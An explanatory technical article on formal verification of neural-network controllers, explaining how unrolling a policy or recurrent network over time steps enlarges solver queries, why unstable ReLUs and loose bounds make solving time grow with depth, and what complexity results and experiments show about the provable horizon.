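# How unrolling depth limits the provable horizon in neural trajectory verification

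## Trajectories, unrolled queries and the provable horizon

Neural trajectory verification attempts to prove that a system controlled by a neural network will not fail over a given period. The network might set the rate at which a computer sends data, or choose a robot's next move. Simulation can reveal a failure, but each run covers only one of infinitely many starting situations, whereas a proof covers them all. Such proofs are now routine for a single decision by a moderately sized network, but not for a long series of decisions. The usual method copies the network once for every time step and gives all the copies to a solver as one problem, which quickly becomes too hard to solve as steps are added. The number of copies the solver can handle therefore tends to limit how many time steps a proof can cover.

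### A network in a loop

The network in question is a policy network: a function N that maps the state observed at each time step to an action. The environment (a data link, a road, the physics of a robot arm) responds to that action, and a model E of the environment gives the next state:

x(t+1) = E(x(t), N(x(t)))

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes the loop in the same way. A trajectory is the sequence x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on that the loop produces. The start set S contains the initial states for which the property has to hold, and the bad set B contains the states to avoid, such as collisions. The system is safe if no trajectory that begins in S enters B. If the environment can react in several ways, E allows several next states, and safety has to hold for all of them.

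Most tools verify individual decisions rather than trajectories. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish step-wise verification, which examines one decision of the network in isolation, from multi-step verification, which follows the network and its environment over successive steps. Only three entries in their table of methods are multi-step, which they attribute to the environment model and the long horizon making the problem much harder to scale. Step-wise proofs can't replace multi-step ones, because a robot can choose a permissible action at each step and still steer itself into a corner where every action ends in a collision.

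The difficulty comes from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each neuron in a typical network computes a weighted sum z of the values in the previous layer and passes it through a ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). A ReLU is in its active phase when it passes z on unchanged and in its inactive phase when it outputs zero. If the phase of every ReLU were known, the network would reduce to a linear function, and linear constraints are easy to solve. A ReLU's phase is fixed if the possible values of z are all above zero or all below it. Otherwise the ReLU is unstable, and the solver may have to try both phases.

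### How solvers decide a query

A query is a question put to a verifier: does any input in an allowed set lead to a bad outcome? SAT (satisfiable) means yes, and the verifier returns such an input as a counterexample. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means no, so the property holds. A complete verifier always answers correctly if it has enough time and memory. With a time limit, it behaves like an incomplete verifier and leaves some queries unanswered, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

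*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) includes a tiny network that illustrates the main methods. It has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, with sum s. One ReLU outputs a = max(0, s), the other outputs b = max(0, −s), and the network outputs y = −a − b. The property to verify is that y always stays above −5, so the query is whether a + b can reach 5. It cannot, because at least one of a and b is always zero and the other is at most 4, but a solver has to establish this by calculation.

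A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search over logical cases with a procedure for arithmetic. A simplex-based SMT solver builds on the simplex method for linear constraints. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave every ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and let the solver break constraints temporarily. The solver starts from a trial assignment, repairs the linear constraints, and then repairs any ReLU whose two variables disagree. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, the solver splits the problem into an active and an inactive case. In the small network, the linear constraints alone permit a = 4 and b = 1, which no real input produces. If the solver splits on the first ReLU, both cases fail, so the answer is UNSAT. In the active case, b is zero and a would have to be 5, above its maximum of 4. The inactive case fails in the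 same way with a and b exchanged. Marabou, the successor tool, no longer uses the repair loop. In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report that the default procedure now minimises a measure of the total violation of the ReLU constraints, and that the tool recomputes bounds on the neurons at every new state of the search.

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a set of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values. To express a ReLU in that form, the "big-M" encoding adds a variable d that is either 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input z between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, and output v, the constraints are:

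v ≥ 0,  v ≥ z,  v ≤ u·d,  v ≤ z − l·(1 − d),  d ∈ {0, 1}

Setting d = 1 forces v = z, the active phase, and d = 0 forces v = 0, the inactive phase. Only unstable ReLUs need such a variable. A MILP solver first lets d take any value between 0 and 1 and solves the resulting linear program. If this relaxed version has no solution, the answer is UNSAT. If it has one with fractional values of d, the solver fixes one of them at 0 and then at 1, and repeats. The name "big-M" comes from versions that use a single large constant M in place of u and −l, and the size of M can greatly affect solving time. In the small network, the relaxed constraints allow a + b to rise to M, so the solver excludes 5 immediately when M = 4 but has to branch when M = 10. Tjeng and colleagues saw the same effect at scale on a classifier of handwritten digits. When they computed the bounds over all valid images instead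 of the small neighbourhood they were checking, mean solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

Branch and bound treats the query as a problem of minimising y. The solver quickly computes a lower bound on y over the whole input region. If the bound is above −5, the region contains no counterexample and the solver discards it. Otherwise, the solver splits the region, either by halving the range of an input or by fixing the phase of an unstable ReLU, and bounds y on each piece. If it finds a concrete input that gives −5 or less, it stops and returns SAT. On the small network, plain interval arithmetic gives a ≤ 4 and b ≤ 4, hence y ≥ −8, which is too low to rule out a counterexample. Fixing the phase of one ReLU gives two pieces, each with y ≥ −4, which proves the property. Halving both input ranges also proves it, but takes four pieces.

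These families overlap. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex is a special case of branch and bound, and MILP solvers also use branch and bound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best-performing tools converge on branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of pieces at once, according to Li and colleagues.

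### The unrolled query

Nothing in these methods refers to time. To ask about k steps, the user unrolls the loop: the query contains k copies of the network and of the environment model, with the state that leaves one copy entering the next. Written out, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the query is whether states x(0), …, x(k) exist such that

x(0) ∈ S
∧ x(1) = E(x(0), N(x(0))) ∧ … ∧ x(k) = E(x(k−1), N(x(k−1)))
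∧ ( x(1) ∈ B ∨ … ∨ x(k) ∈ B )

If S and B do not overlap, UNSAT proves that every trajectory from the start set stays safe for k steps. All k copies share the same weights, but different values flow through them, so a ReLU that is active in one copy may be inactive in the next. The solver has to determine each phase separately, so the query grows with every step. Wu and colleagues describe this method for Marabou, which treats the chain as a single deep network with x(0) as its input and the final state as its output. Simplex and MILP solvers require the environment model to be written as linear or piecewise-linear equations, whereas α,β-CROWN can bound more general nonlinear functions.

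Recurrent networks lead to the same formula without an environment. Their memory, which consists of values computed at one step and used in the next, takes the place of the environment state. If m(t) is the memory after step t and i(t) is the input at that step, then m(t) = R(m(t−1), i(t)), where R is one evaluation of the network. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes the loop in the usual diagram of a recurrent network as shorthand for an infinite family of loop-free networks, one for each input length. Unlike with an environment, the uncertainty comes from the inputs, because the memory normally starts at zero while the input at each step can be anything in the allowed range.

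*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) gives an example small enough to check by hand. One neuron adds the current input, which lies between −3 and 3, to its memory and applies a ReLU. The query is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. It is UNSAT because the output grows by at most 3 per step and so cannot exceed 15. Adding a sixth copy of the network makes the query SAT, since six inputs of 3 give 18. The five-step proof is correct, but it covers only those five steps.

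### Depth, horizon and physical time

The unrolling depth is the number k of copies in one query. The provable horizon is the number of steps for which a verifier has proved the property from the whole start set within the given resources. In plain unrolling, the horizon is the largest depth at which the solver returned UNSAT before it ran out of time or memory. A query with twenty copies that times out has depth twenty but does not extend the horizon, and neither does a proof that covers only a small part of the start set. The horizon can exceed the depth, for instance when a verifier proves one step at a time and passes a set of possible states from each step to the next.

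Physical time is the number of steps multiplied by the length of a step. An example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues uses a step length of 0.1, so ten steps cover one unit of time. In Pensieve, a controller that picks the resolution of streamed video, a step is one chunk of video. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) uses four-second chunks, so five steps cover twenty seconds of footage. Horizons in seconds are therefore hard to compare across studies. A modeller can double the horizon by doubling the step length, without any progress in verification, and may then miss a violation that occurs between two steps.

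The letter k also appears in k-induction, where the verifier checks that no k consecutive safe steps, starting from any state, can lead to a bad state, and separately checks that the first k steps from the start set are safe. If both queries are UNSAT, the property holds for runs of every length.

Amir and colleagues used a version of this on Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. They wanted to prove that Aurora eventually lowers its sending rate if network conditions stay poor. To do this, they only had to show that every window of k consecutive steps, wherever it starts, includes a decrease. The verifier returned UNSAT at k = 5 after about 4.5 hours. This result covers infinite runs, whereas plain unrolling to the same depth would cover only five steps. However, a window may begin in a state that no real run ever reaches. A SAT answer from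 such a window is inconclusive, and the verifier has to try a larger k, with more copies of the neural network.

### Finding a violation and excluding one

The same unrolled formula can be used to show that a system is unsafe or to prove that it is safe for k steps. One bad trajectory is enough to show that the system is unsafe, even if it was found by random simulation, and checking that trajectory takes only k evaluations of the network and the environment model. NNV, one of the tools in the 2025 competition, begins by simulating a fixed number of samples and attempts a proof only if none of them fails. To prove that the system is safe for k steps, the solver has to rule out a violation in every case, and even a million failed attempts to find a violation don't prove that any case is safe.

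The competition rules reflect this asymmetry. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it (in 2025 a few of these replays failed because different hardware rounded differently). A tool that answers UNSAT doesn't have to supply a proof, though Kaulen and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal. Such proofs can be large. For the networks in ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, a counterexample consists of five numbers. Wu and colleagues report UNSAT certificates for 113 of 180 benchmarks on these networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. The certificates contain more than 1.46 million closed cases in total, about 13,000 per benchmark.

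SAT queries can still be slow. In the original ACAS Xu experiments by Katz and colleagues, one property failed on 35 networks, and finding each counterexample took about 40 minutes on average. Another property held on 42 networks, and each proof took only about five minutes, but a single proof elsewhere in the experiments took 50 hours. Solving time depends on how constrained the query is as well as on the answer.

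If unrolling finds a violation at step 3, the search can stop, because the violation stands however long the run continues. An UNSAT answer at depth 3 leaves step 4 unchecked, and checking it requires a larger query. This limited the earlier version of the tool that Amir and colleagues used on Aurora. It found violations in several controllers but could not prove properties of practical significance without very strong assumptions, such as every run ending after very few steps.

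## How each added step enlarges the query

Each time step in an unrolled query adds another copy of the network and of the environment model, so the size of the query is easy to predict. The number of unstable ReLUs, which determines how many combinations of phases the solver may have to consider, is harder to predict because it can rise with every step or stop rising after a few.

### What one step adds

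Suppose that the state consists of p numbers and the action of q numbers, and that the network has r ReLUs. An encoding in the style of Reluplex uses two variables for each ReLU. The environment model needs e variables for intermediate results. If the environment can react in several ways, another w variables describe whatever the state and the action leave open, such as the strength of the wind. At unrolling depth k, the query contains:

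- p + k·(p + q + 2r + e + w) variables
- k·r ReLUs, plus any in the environment model

The p at the front represents the start state, and the rest of the expression grows in proportion to k. The constraints grow at the same rate because each copy repeats the same equations with new variables. The property also grows, since each extra step adds another point where a trajectory could enter the bad set.

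The environment model often has ReLUs of its own. Piecewise-linear solvers cannot handle the sines in a pendulum's equations, so Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, trained a second ReLU network to approximate its motion. Each time step then adds both networks to the query.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) proves that this growth is linear for a broad class of systems. The equations for t steps need at most t + 1 times as many variables as the equations for one step, counting the discrete variables that encode phases. The result also covers several networks acting in one environment, where each step adds a copy of every network.

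For a feed-forward network that controls a linear system, *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) gives exact counts of the variables and equations that each step adds. A hybrid zonotope describes a set with linear equations in which some variables range from −1 to 1 and others can only be −1 or 1. Each ReLU adds four continuous variables, one two-valued variable and three equations, and each step adds p further equations. After k steps with a network of r ReLUs, the description of the reachable set has gained 4kr continuous variables, kr two-valued variables and k(p + 3r) equations. The counts in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023), which works backwards from the bad states, also rise in proportion to the number of steps.

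The w variables differ from the rest because the start state does not determine their values. In a deterministic loop, the start state fixes the whole trajectory, so a twenty-step query has many more variables than a one-step query, but the solver still chooses only the start state. In a non-deterministic environment, the solver also chooses new values at every step, and a violation may depend on any combination of them. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of a simulated lunar lander that wind can push off course at each step.

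### Recurrent networks and repeated history

Jacoby and colleagues calculate that unrolling a recurrent network with n memory units to t steps adds (t − 1)·n nodes. In their one-neuron example from the previous section, the five-step version has five times as many neurons as the original. The number of inputs also grows with each step. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied speaker-recognition networks that read 40 numbers at each step, so a 20-step query has 800 uncertain inputs.

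Layers without memory may not need to be copied for every step. In the larger speaker-recognition networks, five ordinary layers of 32 ReLUs each follow the layers with memory. If the query concerns only the network's prediction of the speaker after step 20, those 160 ReLUs need to appear only once, because their outputs at earlier steps don't affect later steps. Eight memory units add 19 × 8 = 152 nodes over the same period. For a controller, every copy needs the whole network because each action changes the next state.

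A recurrent controller can make the query grow much faster than linearly if the encoding is wasteful. RNSVerify, the tool by Akintunde and colleagues, computes each action by rerunning the recurrent network over the entire history of observations. Step 1 needs one evaluation of the network, step 2 needs two more, and so on, for a total of 36 over eight steps. Passing observations that the network has not yet used through its earlier layers takes further variables. In one of the two versions that Akintunde and colleagues tried, the observations pass through unchanged. In the other, the input weights first convert each observation into one value for each of the 16 hidden units, so there is more to pass along. The table compares both versions with eight equal steps.

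| Steps | Variables, observations converted at the outset | Variables, observations unchanged | Variables if every step cost the same as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 | 273 |
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 546 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 1,092 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 2,184 |

Both sets of counts fit a cubic formula exactly at all eight depths. Hosseini and colleagues avoid the excess by storing the memory as a variable and defining its value after each step from its value after the previous step. Every evaluation of the network then appears only once, and the growth is linear again.

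### Five copies of Aurora

Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data, shows how much the numbers of ReLUs and free inputs can differ. According to Amir and colleagues, it has 30 inputs: three measurements of network conditions for each of its ten most recent decisions. Its single hidden layer has 48 ReLUs. Five copies have 5 × 48 = 240 ReLUs and 5 × 30 = 150 inputs.

Most of those inputs are duplicates. At each step, Aurora drops the oldest observation and adds a new one, so consecutive inputs share nine of their ten observations. Five copies contain only 10 + 4 = 14 different observations, or 42 numbers. Each new step adds 48 ReLUs but only three free input values, so at depth k there are 48k ReLUs and 27 + 3k free input values.

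The solver can use this overlap only if the query encodes it. Amir and colleagues add constraints that force consecutive inputs to agree on their shared observations, which narrows the search. Without these constraints, the solver could assign the second copy a history that contradicts the first copy's, and return a violation that no real run could produce.

The overlap also limits which phases can occur together. Because Aurora has only one hidden layer, each ReLU changes phase along a flat boundary in the space of free inputs. In 42 dimensions, 240 such boundaries create at most about 2^157 regions, compared with 2^240 conceivable combinations of phases. Both numbers are too large to enumerate, so a solver has to rule out nearly all combinations without examining them individually.

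### Total and unstable ReLUs

Only unstable ReLUs can force a solver to try both phases. U unstable ReLUs allow up to 2^U combinations of phases (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025). Each additional ReLU that the bounds fix to a single phase halves this maximum.

The unstable ReLUs can be a small minority. In one image classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested, an average of about 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs were possibly unstable. Solving time correlated much more closely with that number than with the total number of ReLUs. Solving took about a hundred times as long for a second classifier with the same architecture.

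In an unrolled query, the same ReLU can be unstable in one copy of the network and stable in the next. Whether it is unstable in a given copy depends on the range of states entering that copy and on how tightly the verifier bounds that range.

### An example with one ReLU per step

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show the effect:

x' = 1.5x − ReLU(x − 1)

Without control, the state x would grow by half at each step. The controller does nothing while x is below 1 and subtracts x − 1 from the next state once x is above 1. The next state x' is therefore 1.5x when x is below 1 and 0.5x + 1 when x is above 1. In the second case, each step halves the distance between the state and 2.

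Let the start set be [0.4, 0.64]. A larger state always leads to a larger next state, so following the two endpoints gives the exact range after each of the next four steps: [0.6, 0.96], [0.9, 1.44], [1.35, 1.72] and [1.675, 1.86]. The ReLU is unstable only if the range of incoming states has 1 in its interior. Among the first five copies, only the third has an unstable ReLU, because it receives states between 0.9 and 1.44.

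A verifier normally can't follow endpoints like this, because real systems have many dimensions and don't preserve order. The simplest substitute is interval arithmetic, which bounds each term of the formula separately and then combines the bounds. It makes no error in the first two steps, where the ReLU outputs zero. In the third step, x lies between 0.9 and 1.44, so 1.5x lies between 1.35 and 2.16 and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.44. Subtracting the second range from the first gives:

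[1.35 − 0.44, 2.16 − 0] = [0.91, 2.16]

The lower end is too low because it uses x = 0.9 in one term and x = 1.44 in the other, although x has the same value in both. The next step starts from this inflated range and repeats the error, which gives [1.365 − 1.16, 3.24 − 0] = [0.205, 3.24].

| Copy | True range of incoming states | True status of the ReLU | Range from interval arithmetic | Status according to interval arithmetic |
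|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.4, 0.64] | inactive | [0.4, 0.64] | inactive |
| 2 | [0.6, 0.96] | inactive | [0.6, 0.96] | inactive |
| 3 | [0.9, 1.44] | unstable | [0.9, 1.44] | unstable |
| 4 | [1.35, 1.72] | active | [0.91, 2.16] | unstable |
| 5 | [1.675, 1.86] | active | [0.205, 3.24] | unstable |

The solver has one unstable ReLU and two phase patterns to check with exact ranges, but three unstable ReLUs and eight patterns with interval arithmetic. Six of those eight patterns never occur, but the solver still has to rule them out.

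The gap between the exact and interval ranges widens with depth. From the third step on, every true state lies between 1 and 2, so no later copy is unstable, but the interval range keeps growing in both directions and makes every later copy appear unstable. At depth 20, the exact ranges still leave one unstable ReLU, while interval arithmetic leaves 18, or 262,144 activation patterns.

### Instability from the dynamics and from loose bounds

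The third copy in this example is unstable because some trajectories have passed 1 by then and others haven't. Tighter bounds can't fix its phase, though a smaller start set might. The fourth and fifth copies are unstable only because the bounds are loose, so a verifier with tighter bounds (the subject of a later section) can fix the phase of both.

If the same system starts from the wider set [0.4, 1.2], the first three copies are truly unstable, but only four of the eight phase patterns occur. Once a state passes 1, it never falls below it again, so a ReLU that becomes active stays active. Because the phases at different steps depend on each other, 2^U can greatly overstate the number of possible patterns.

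Other systems do produce every pattern, such as the tent map, a standard example of chaos that a single ReLU can express as x' = 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5). Each step stretches both halves of the interval [0, 1] over the whole interval, reversing the upper half. If the start set is all of [0, 1], every copy of the ReLU is truly unstable and all 2^k phase patterns occur. At depth 10 there are 1,024 patterns, and even perfect bounds would not remove any.

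A contracting system instead draws trajectories together. The range of states shrinks from step to step until it usually lies on one side of each ReLU's threshold, so there may be few truly unstable ReLUs at any depth. Many controllers are meant to contract the system, because their purpose is to bring it to rest at a target. But if the target lies exactly on a ReLU's threshold, that ReLU can stay unstable however small the range becomes.

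New inputs at every step can also keep a ReLU unstable. Hosseini and colleagues give a small recurrent network in which this happens alongside loose bounds. At each step it receives two new inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and computes:

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + previous z)

The memory z starts at zero. The ReLU for y₂ is always active, since its input cannot be negative. The ReLU for y₁ is unstable at every step, because either of the new inputs may be the larger one. The ReLU for z is always inactive, because y₁ never exceeds y₂, so z stays at zero. But interval arithmetic treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated, so its upper bound on z rises to 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. After t steps, the query contains 3t ReLUs. Only t of them are truly unstable, but interval arithmetic classifies 2t as unstable.

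### Published counts by time step

Few studies report how many ReLUs are unstable at each time step. Most give the size of the network, the depth and the solving time, which don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the dynamics and how much from the bounds.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) is an exception. Its system consists of two carts with springs and dampers. One recurrent network with four memory units models the carts' dynamics and another with eight controls them, so each step evaluates 12 hidden ReLUs. The cumulative number of unstable ReLUs after one, two, three and four steps was 3, 5, 6 and 9. The hidden layers alone contribute 48 ReLUs over four steps, so fewer than a fifth were unstable, and the worst case falls from 2^48 phase patterns to 2^9, or 512.

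Zhang and Xu describe their method as working without unrolling, but the description of the reachable set still gains a binary variable for every unstable ReLU. They say the number of unstable ReLUs depends on the size of the start set, the size of the network and the number of steps. In their experiment, the four steps added 3, 2, 1 and 3 unstable ReLUs, but four steps are too few to show whether the total would level off. Some of these ReLUs may also be stable, because Zhang and Xu identified them with approximate bounds.

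Tran and colleagues provide less direct evidence, but over more time steps. Their exact method passes a set of possible values through a recurrent network and splits the set in two wherever a ReLU can take either phase. The final number of sets therefore indicates how many phase patterns the method had to keep separate. In the worst case it is 2^(Tn + p) after T steps, where n is the number of memory units and p is now the number of outputs. They ran one small network on 25 different inputs, repeating each input at every step and allowing the same small perturbation each time. The table gives the number of sets for four of these inputs.

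| Input | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No. 8 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| No. 4 | 2 | 14 | 101 | 784 |
| No. 24 | 3 | 34 | 377 | 4,181 |

Ten of the 25 inputs, including No. 2, never produced more than one set, so every ReLU stayed in a single phase within each of the 20 steps. For No. 8, the number of sets stopped rising by step 10. For No. 24, it grew by a factor of about 1.62 per step. Its four counts are all Fibonacci numbers, as they would be if a single ReLU could take either phase at each step but could never be active twice in a row. All these runs used the same network, number of copies and perturbation size, and differed only in the input around which the perturbation was centred.

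## Why solver time rises with depth, and how fast

A query at depth 8 has eight times as many ReLUs as a query at depth 1, but a solver can take tens of thousands of times as long to solve it. Most of the extra time goes into searching through phase patterns that span all the copies of the network. In experiments that changed only the depth, adding one step usually multiplied the solving time by 1.1 to 10, but a few steps multiplied it by more than 400, and others reduced it.

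### The search tree

MILP solvers, SMT solvers and branch-and-bound verifiers all split the query into a tree of cases. Each node is the query with some ReLUs fixed to their active or inactive phase. At each node, the solver either rules out a violation and closes the node, or splits it on an unstable ReLU.

The total time is the number of nodes multiplied by the average time per node. An added time step affects the number of nodes much more than the time per node, because the linear program at each node grows only in proportion to k, while the number of nodes can double with every unstable ReLU.

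A solver reaches the maximum of 2^U cases only if it has to fix every phase on every branch. If each added time step instead forces it to fix d more phases per branch, the tree has about 2^(dk) closed cases at depth k, and each step multiplies that number by 2^d. The work doubles at every step when d = 1 and grows about tenfold when d = 3.3. A network with a hundred ReLUs can therefore become intractable within a few steps even if nearly all of its ReLUs need no case split.

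Loose bounds raise d. If a ReLU's input lies between a negative l and a positive u, the relaxation lets its output exceed the true value by up to −l·u/(u − l), which is 0.5 for l = −1 and u = 1. The environment model carries this error into the next state, and later copies may amplify it. Suppose each copy multiplies the error it receives by 1.5 and adds 0.01. The total error is about 0.13 after five steps and 1.13 after ten. If the true trajectories stay at least 0.5 away from the bad set, the solver can close the five-step query at the root, without branching. For the ten-step query, it has to fix phases in the early copies until the final error is small enough, and do this separately on each branch.

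The handwritten-digit experiments by Tjeng and colleagues show how bounds affect the size of the search tree, though only for single decisions. The slowdown with looser bounds came mostly from a larger tree, as the mean number of nodes rose from 1.9 to 650 while the time per node only about doubled. With the tighter bounds, at least half of the queries needed no search, but computing those bounds took 3.4 of the 3.5 seconds that the verifier spent on an average image.

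That work dates from 2017, and verifiers have since improved on both factors. α,β-CROWN lowers the time per node through parallel processing, and Marabou closes nodes earlier by computing bounds repeatedly. But parallel processing alone doesn't shrink the tree. If each branch needs 13 more splits, the number of nodes grows by a factor of about 2^13, or 8,192, which offsets most of even a perfect 10,000-fold gain.

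### What complexity theory says about depth

Complexity theory describes how the difficulty of a problem's hardest instances grows with their size. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and unless P = NP, no algorithm solves all instances of any of them in polynomial time. The class coNP is defined the same way, but with certificates for "no" answers. The questions "Can the system fail?" and "Is the system safe?" are therefore equally hard, but the first falls under NP and the second under coNP.

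| Question | Conditions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can one evaluation of a ReLU network give a bad output? | linear constraints describe the input and output sets | NP-complete |
| Can a deterministic loop fail within k steps? | piecewise-linear environment, k in unary | NP-complete |
| Is a non-deterministic loop safe for k steps? | limited number of piecewise-linear reactions per step | coNP-complete |
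| Does a non-deterministic loop satisfy a bounded property about "all" and "some" futures? | as in the row above | PSPACE-hard, in coNEXPTIME |
| Can a deterministic loop ever fail? | no limit on the number of steps | undecidable |

The first result comes from the Reluplex paper by Katz and colleagues. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) reports that the proof had gaps, mainly about how to represent real numbers, and that Sälzer and Lange later closed them.

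The unrolled query is still in NP if the number of steps k is written in unary, as k strokes. With r ReLUs per step, a list of the phases of all k·r ReLUs is a certificate for a violation, because fixing the phases turns the query into a linear program. The list grows in proportion to k, so its length is polynomial in the size of the problem only if k itself counts towards that size. In binary, a horizon of a million steps takes only 20 digits, so the unrolled query is exponentially larger than its description.

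With ordinary networks, the problem is already NP-hard at k = 1. Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016), in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*, proved that repetition can also produce the hardness when the state has only two numbers. They studied continuous piecewise-linear maps and encoded the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the integers in a list add up to a given goal. One state variable stores the position in the list and the sum so far, and the digits of the other encode which integers to include. With the list 3, 5, 7 and the goal 12, the right start state has digits for "skip, take, take". Each time step reads one digit, adds or skips the current integer, and moves to the next. Because each step contributes one binary choice, a list of n integers gives 2^n start states to tell apart. They left open how hard the problem is when k is written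 in binary.

The map in this proof needs new pieces for every integer, so the system becomes more complicated as the number of steps grows. The theorem therefore doesn't show that solving time must grow exponentially for a fixed controller checked to increasing depth, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) proved that bounded safety is still coNP-complete when the environment is non-deterministic, since a single bad path is enough to refute it. Properties that alternate between all possible reactions and some possible reaction are harder to verify. An example is "whatever happens at the first step, some reaction at the second step leads to the goal". The paper proved that verifying such properties is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that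 a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof turns logical formulas with alternating "for all" and "there exists" into these properties, with one time step per variable.

The upper bound, coNEXPTIME, means that a violation has a certificate of at most exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. This bound follows from the size of the encoding. If the environment has b possible reactions at each step, the query size grows like k·b^k for the alternating properties but only like k·b for safety. With b = 3 and k = 10, these equal 590,490 and 30.

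Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer correctly for every system. Schilling and Zimmermann proved this for a single start state, a network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights, and an environment that returns the network's output as the next state. The three numbers in the state represent the current line of a simple program and the values of two counters, and each pass through the loop executes one line. An algorithm that could decide whether the loop ever reaches a certain state could therefore decide whether the program ever stops, which is impossible in general.

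Unrolling to ever greater depth eventually finds any violation that exists, at least for piecewise-linear systems, but it can't always prove that there is none. If the system rounds its state at every step, as real computers do, it has finitely many states, and Bazille and colleagues showed that deciding whether a violation exists then becomes PSPACE-complete.

These are all worst-case results, and restricted classes of networks can be easier. Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, studied linear systems whose controllers combine linear functions through a fixed arrangement of minimum and maximum operations. They can compute the exact set of states after one step, and the computation time is polynomial in the number of neurons. Their result covers only that step, and the next one has to start from a set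 with a more complicated shape.

### The growth factor

To compare experiments, it helps to reduce each one to a single number. The growth factor g is the ratio by which solving time rises when the query gains one step. If g is constant, the time at depth k is

T(k) = C·g^k

where C is a constant that depends on the system and the machine. Solving for k gives the depth that a solver can reach within a time limit T:

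k = log(T/C) / log(g)

A solver that becomes s times faster replaces C by C/s, which adds log(s) to the numerator. So

extra steps = log(s) / log(g)

The same formula applies to a time limit that is s times longer.

| Speed-up s | g = 1.2 | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 3.6 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 25.3 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
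| 10,000 | 50.5 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

A horizon is a whole number of steps, so a gain of 0.28 of a step often leaves it unchanged. A 1.92-fold speed-up lets the solver complete one more depth only if the slower solver was more than about halfway through the next query when it ran out of time.

Lowering g helps far more than a constant speed-up, because it multiplies the reachable depth instead of adding to it. If C is unchanged, reducing g from 10 to 2 makes the reachable depth 3.3 times as large, whatever the time limit.

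### Reluplex against exact sets

In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) compared unrolling with a method that avoids it. They took three existing controllers, for a pendulum, a quadcopter and a satellite, and tried to prove that each keeps its system within a safe region for as many steps as possible. The pendulum, for instance, starts with an angle and angular velocity between −0.35 and 0.35, and both must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Each method had one hour, 16 processor cores and 16 GB of memory.

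| Controller | Steps with Reluplex | Steps with exact sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 51 (found a violation) |
| Quadcopter | 6 | 25 |
| Satellite | 4 | 13 |

The exact method relies on a ReLU network being linear on each of finitely many pieces of its input space. It represents the reachable set after each step as a collection of polygons. To advance one step, it cuts the polygons along the boundaries between the network's pieces, applies the matching linear function to each part, and checks whether any resulting part overlaps the bad set. It can compute the network's pieces once, in advance, and skip states it has already handled at an earlier step.

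Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute the difference mainly to reuse. Reluplex had to start afresh at every depth and repeat its work on the earlier steps. Part of this repetition is that the solver answers the queries for depths 1, 2 and so on before it reaches depth k. If each query takes g times as long as the previous one, all of them together take at most g/(g − 1) times as long as the last one alone, which is 2 times for g = 2 and 1.11 times for g = 10. Skipping the smaller queries would therefore gain at most one step for g = 2 and 0.05 of a step for g = 10, which cannot explain a gap between 2 steps and 51.

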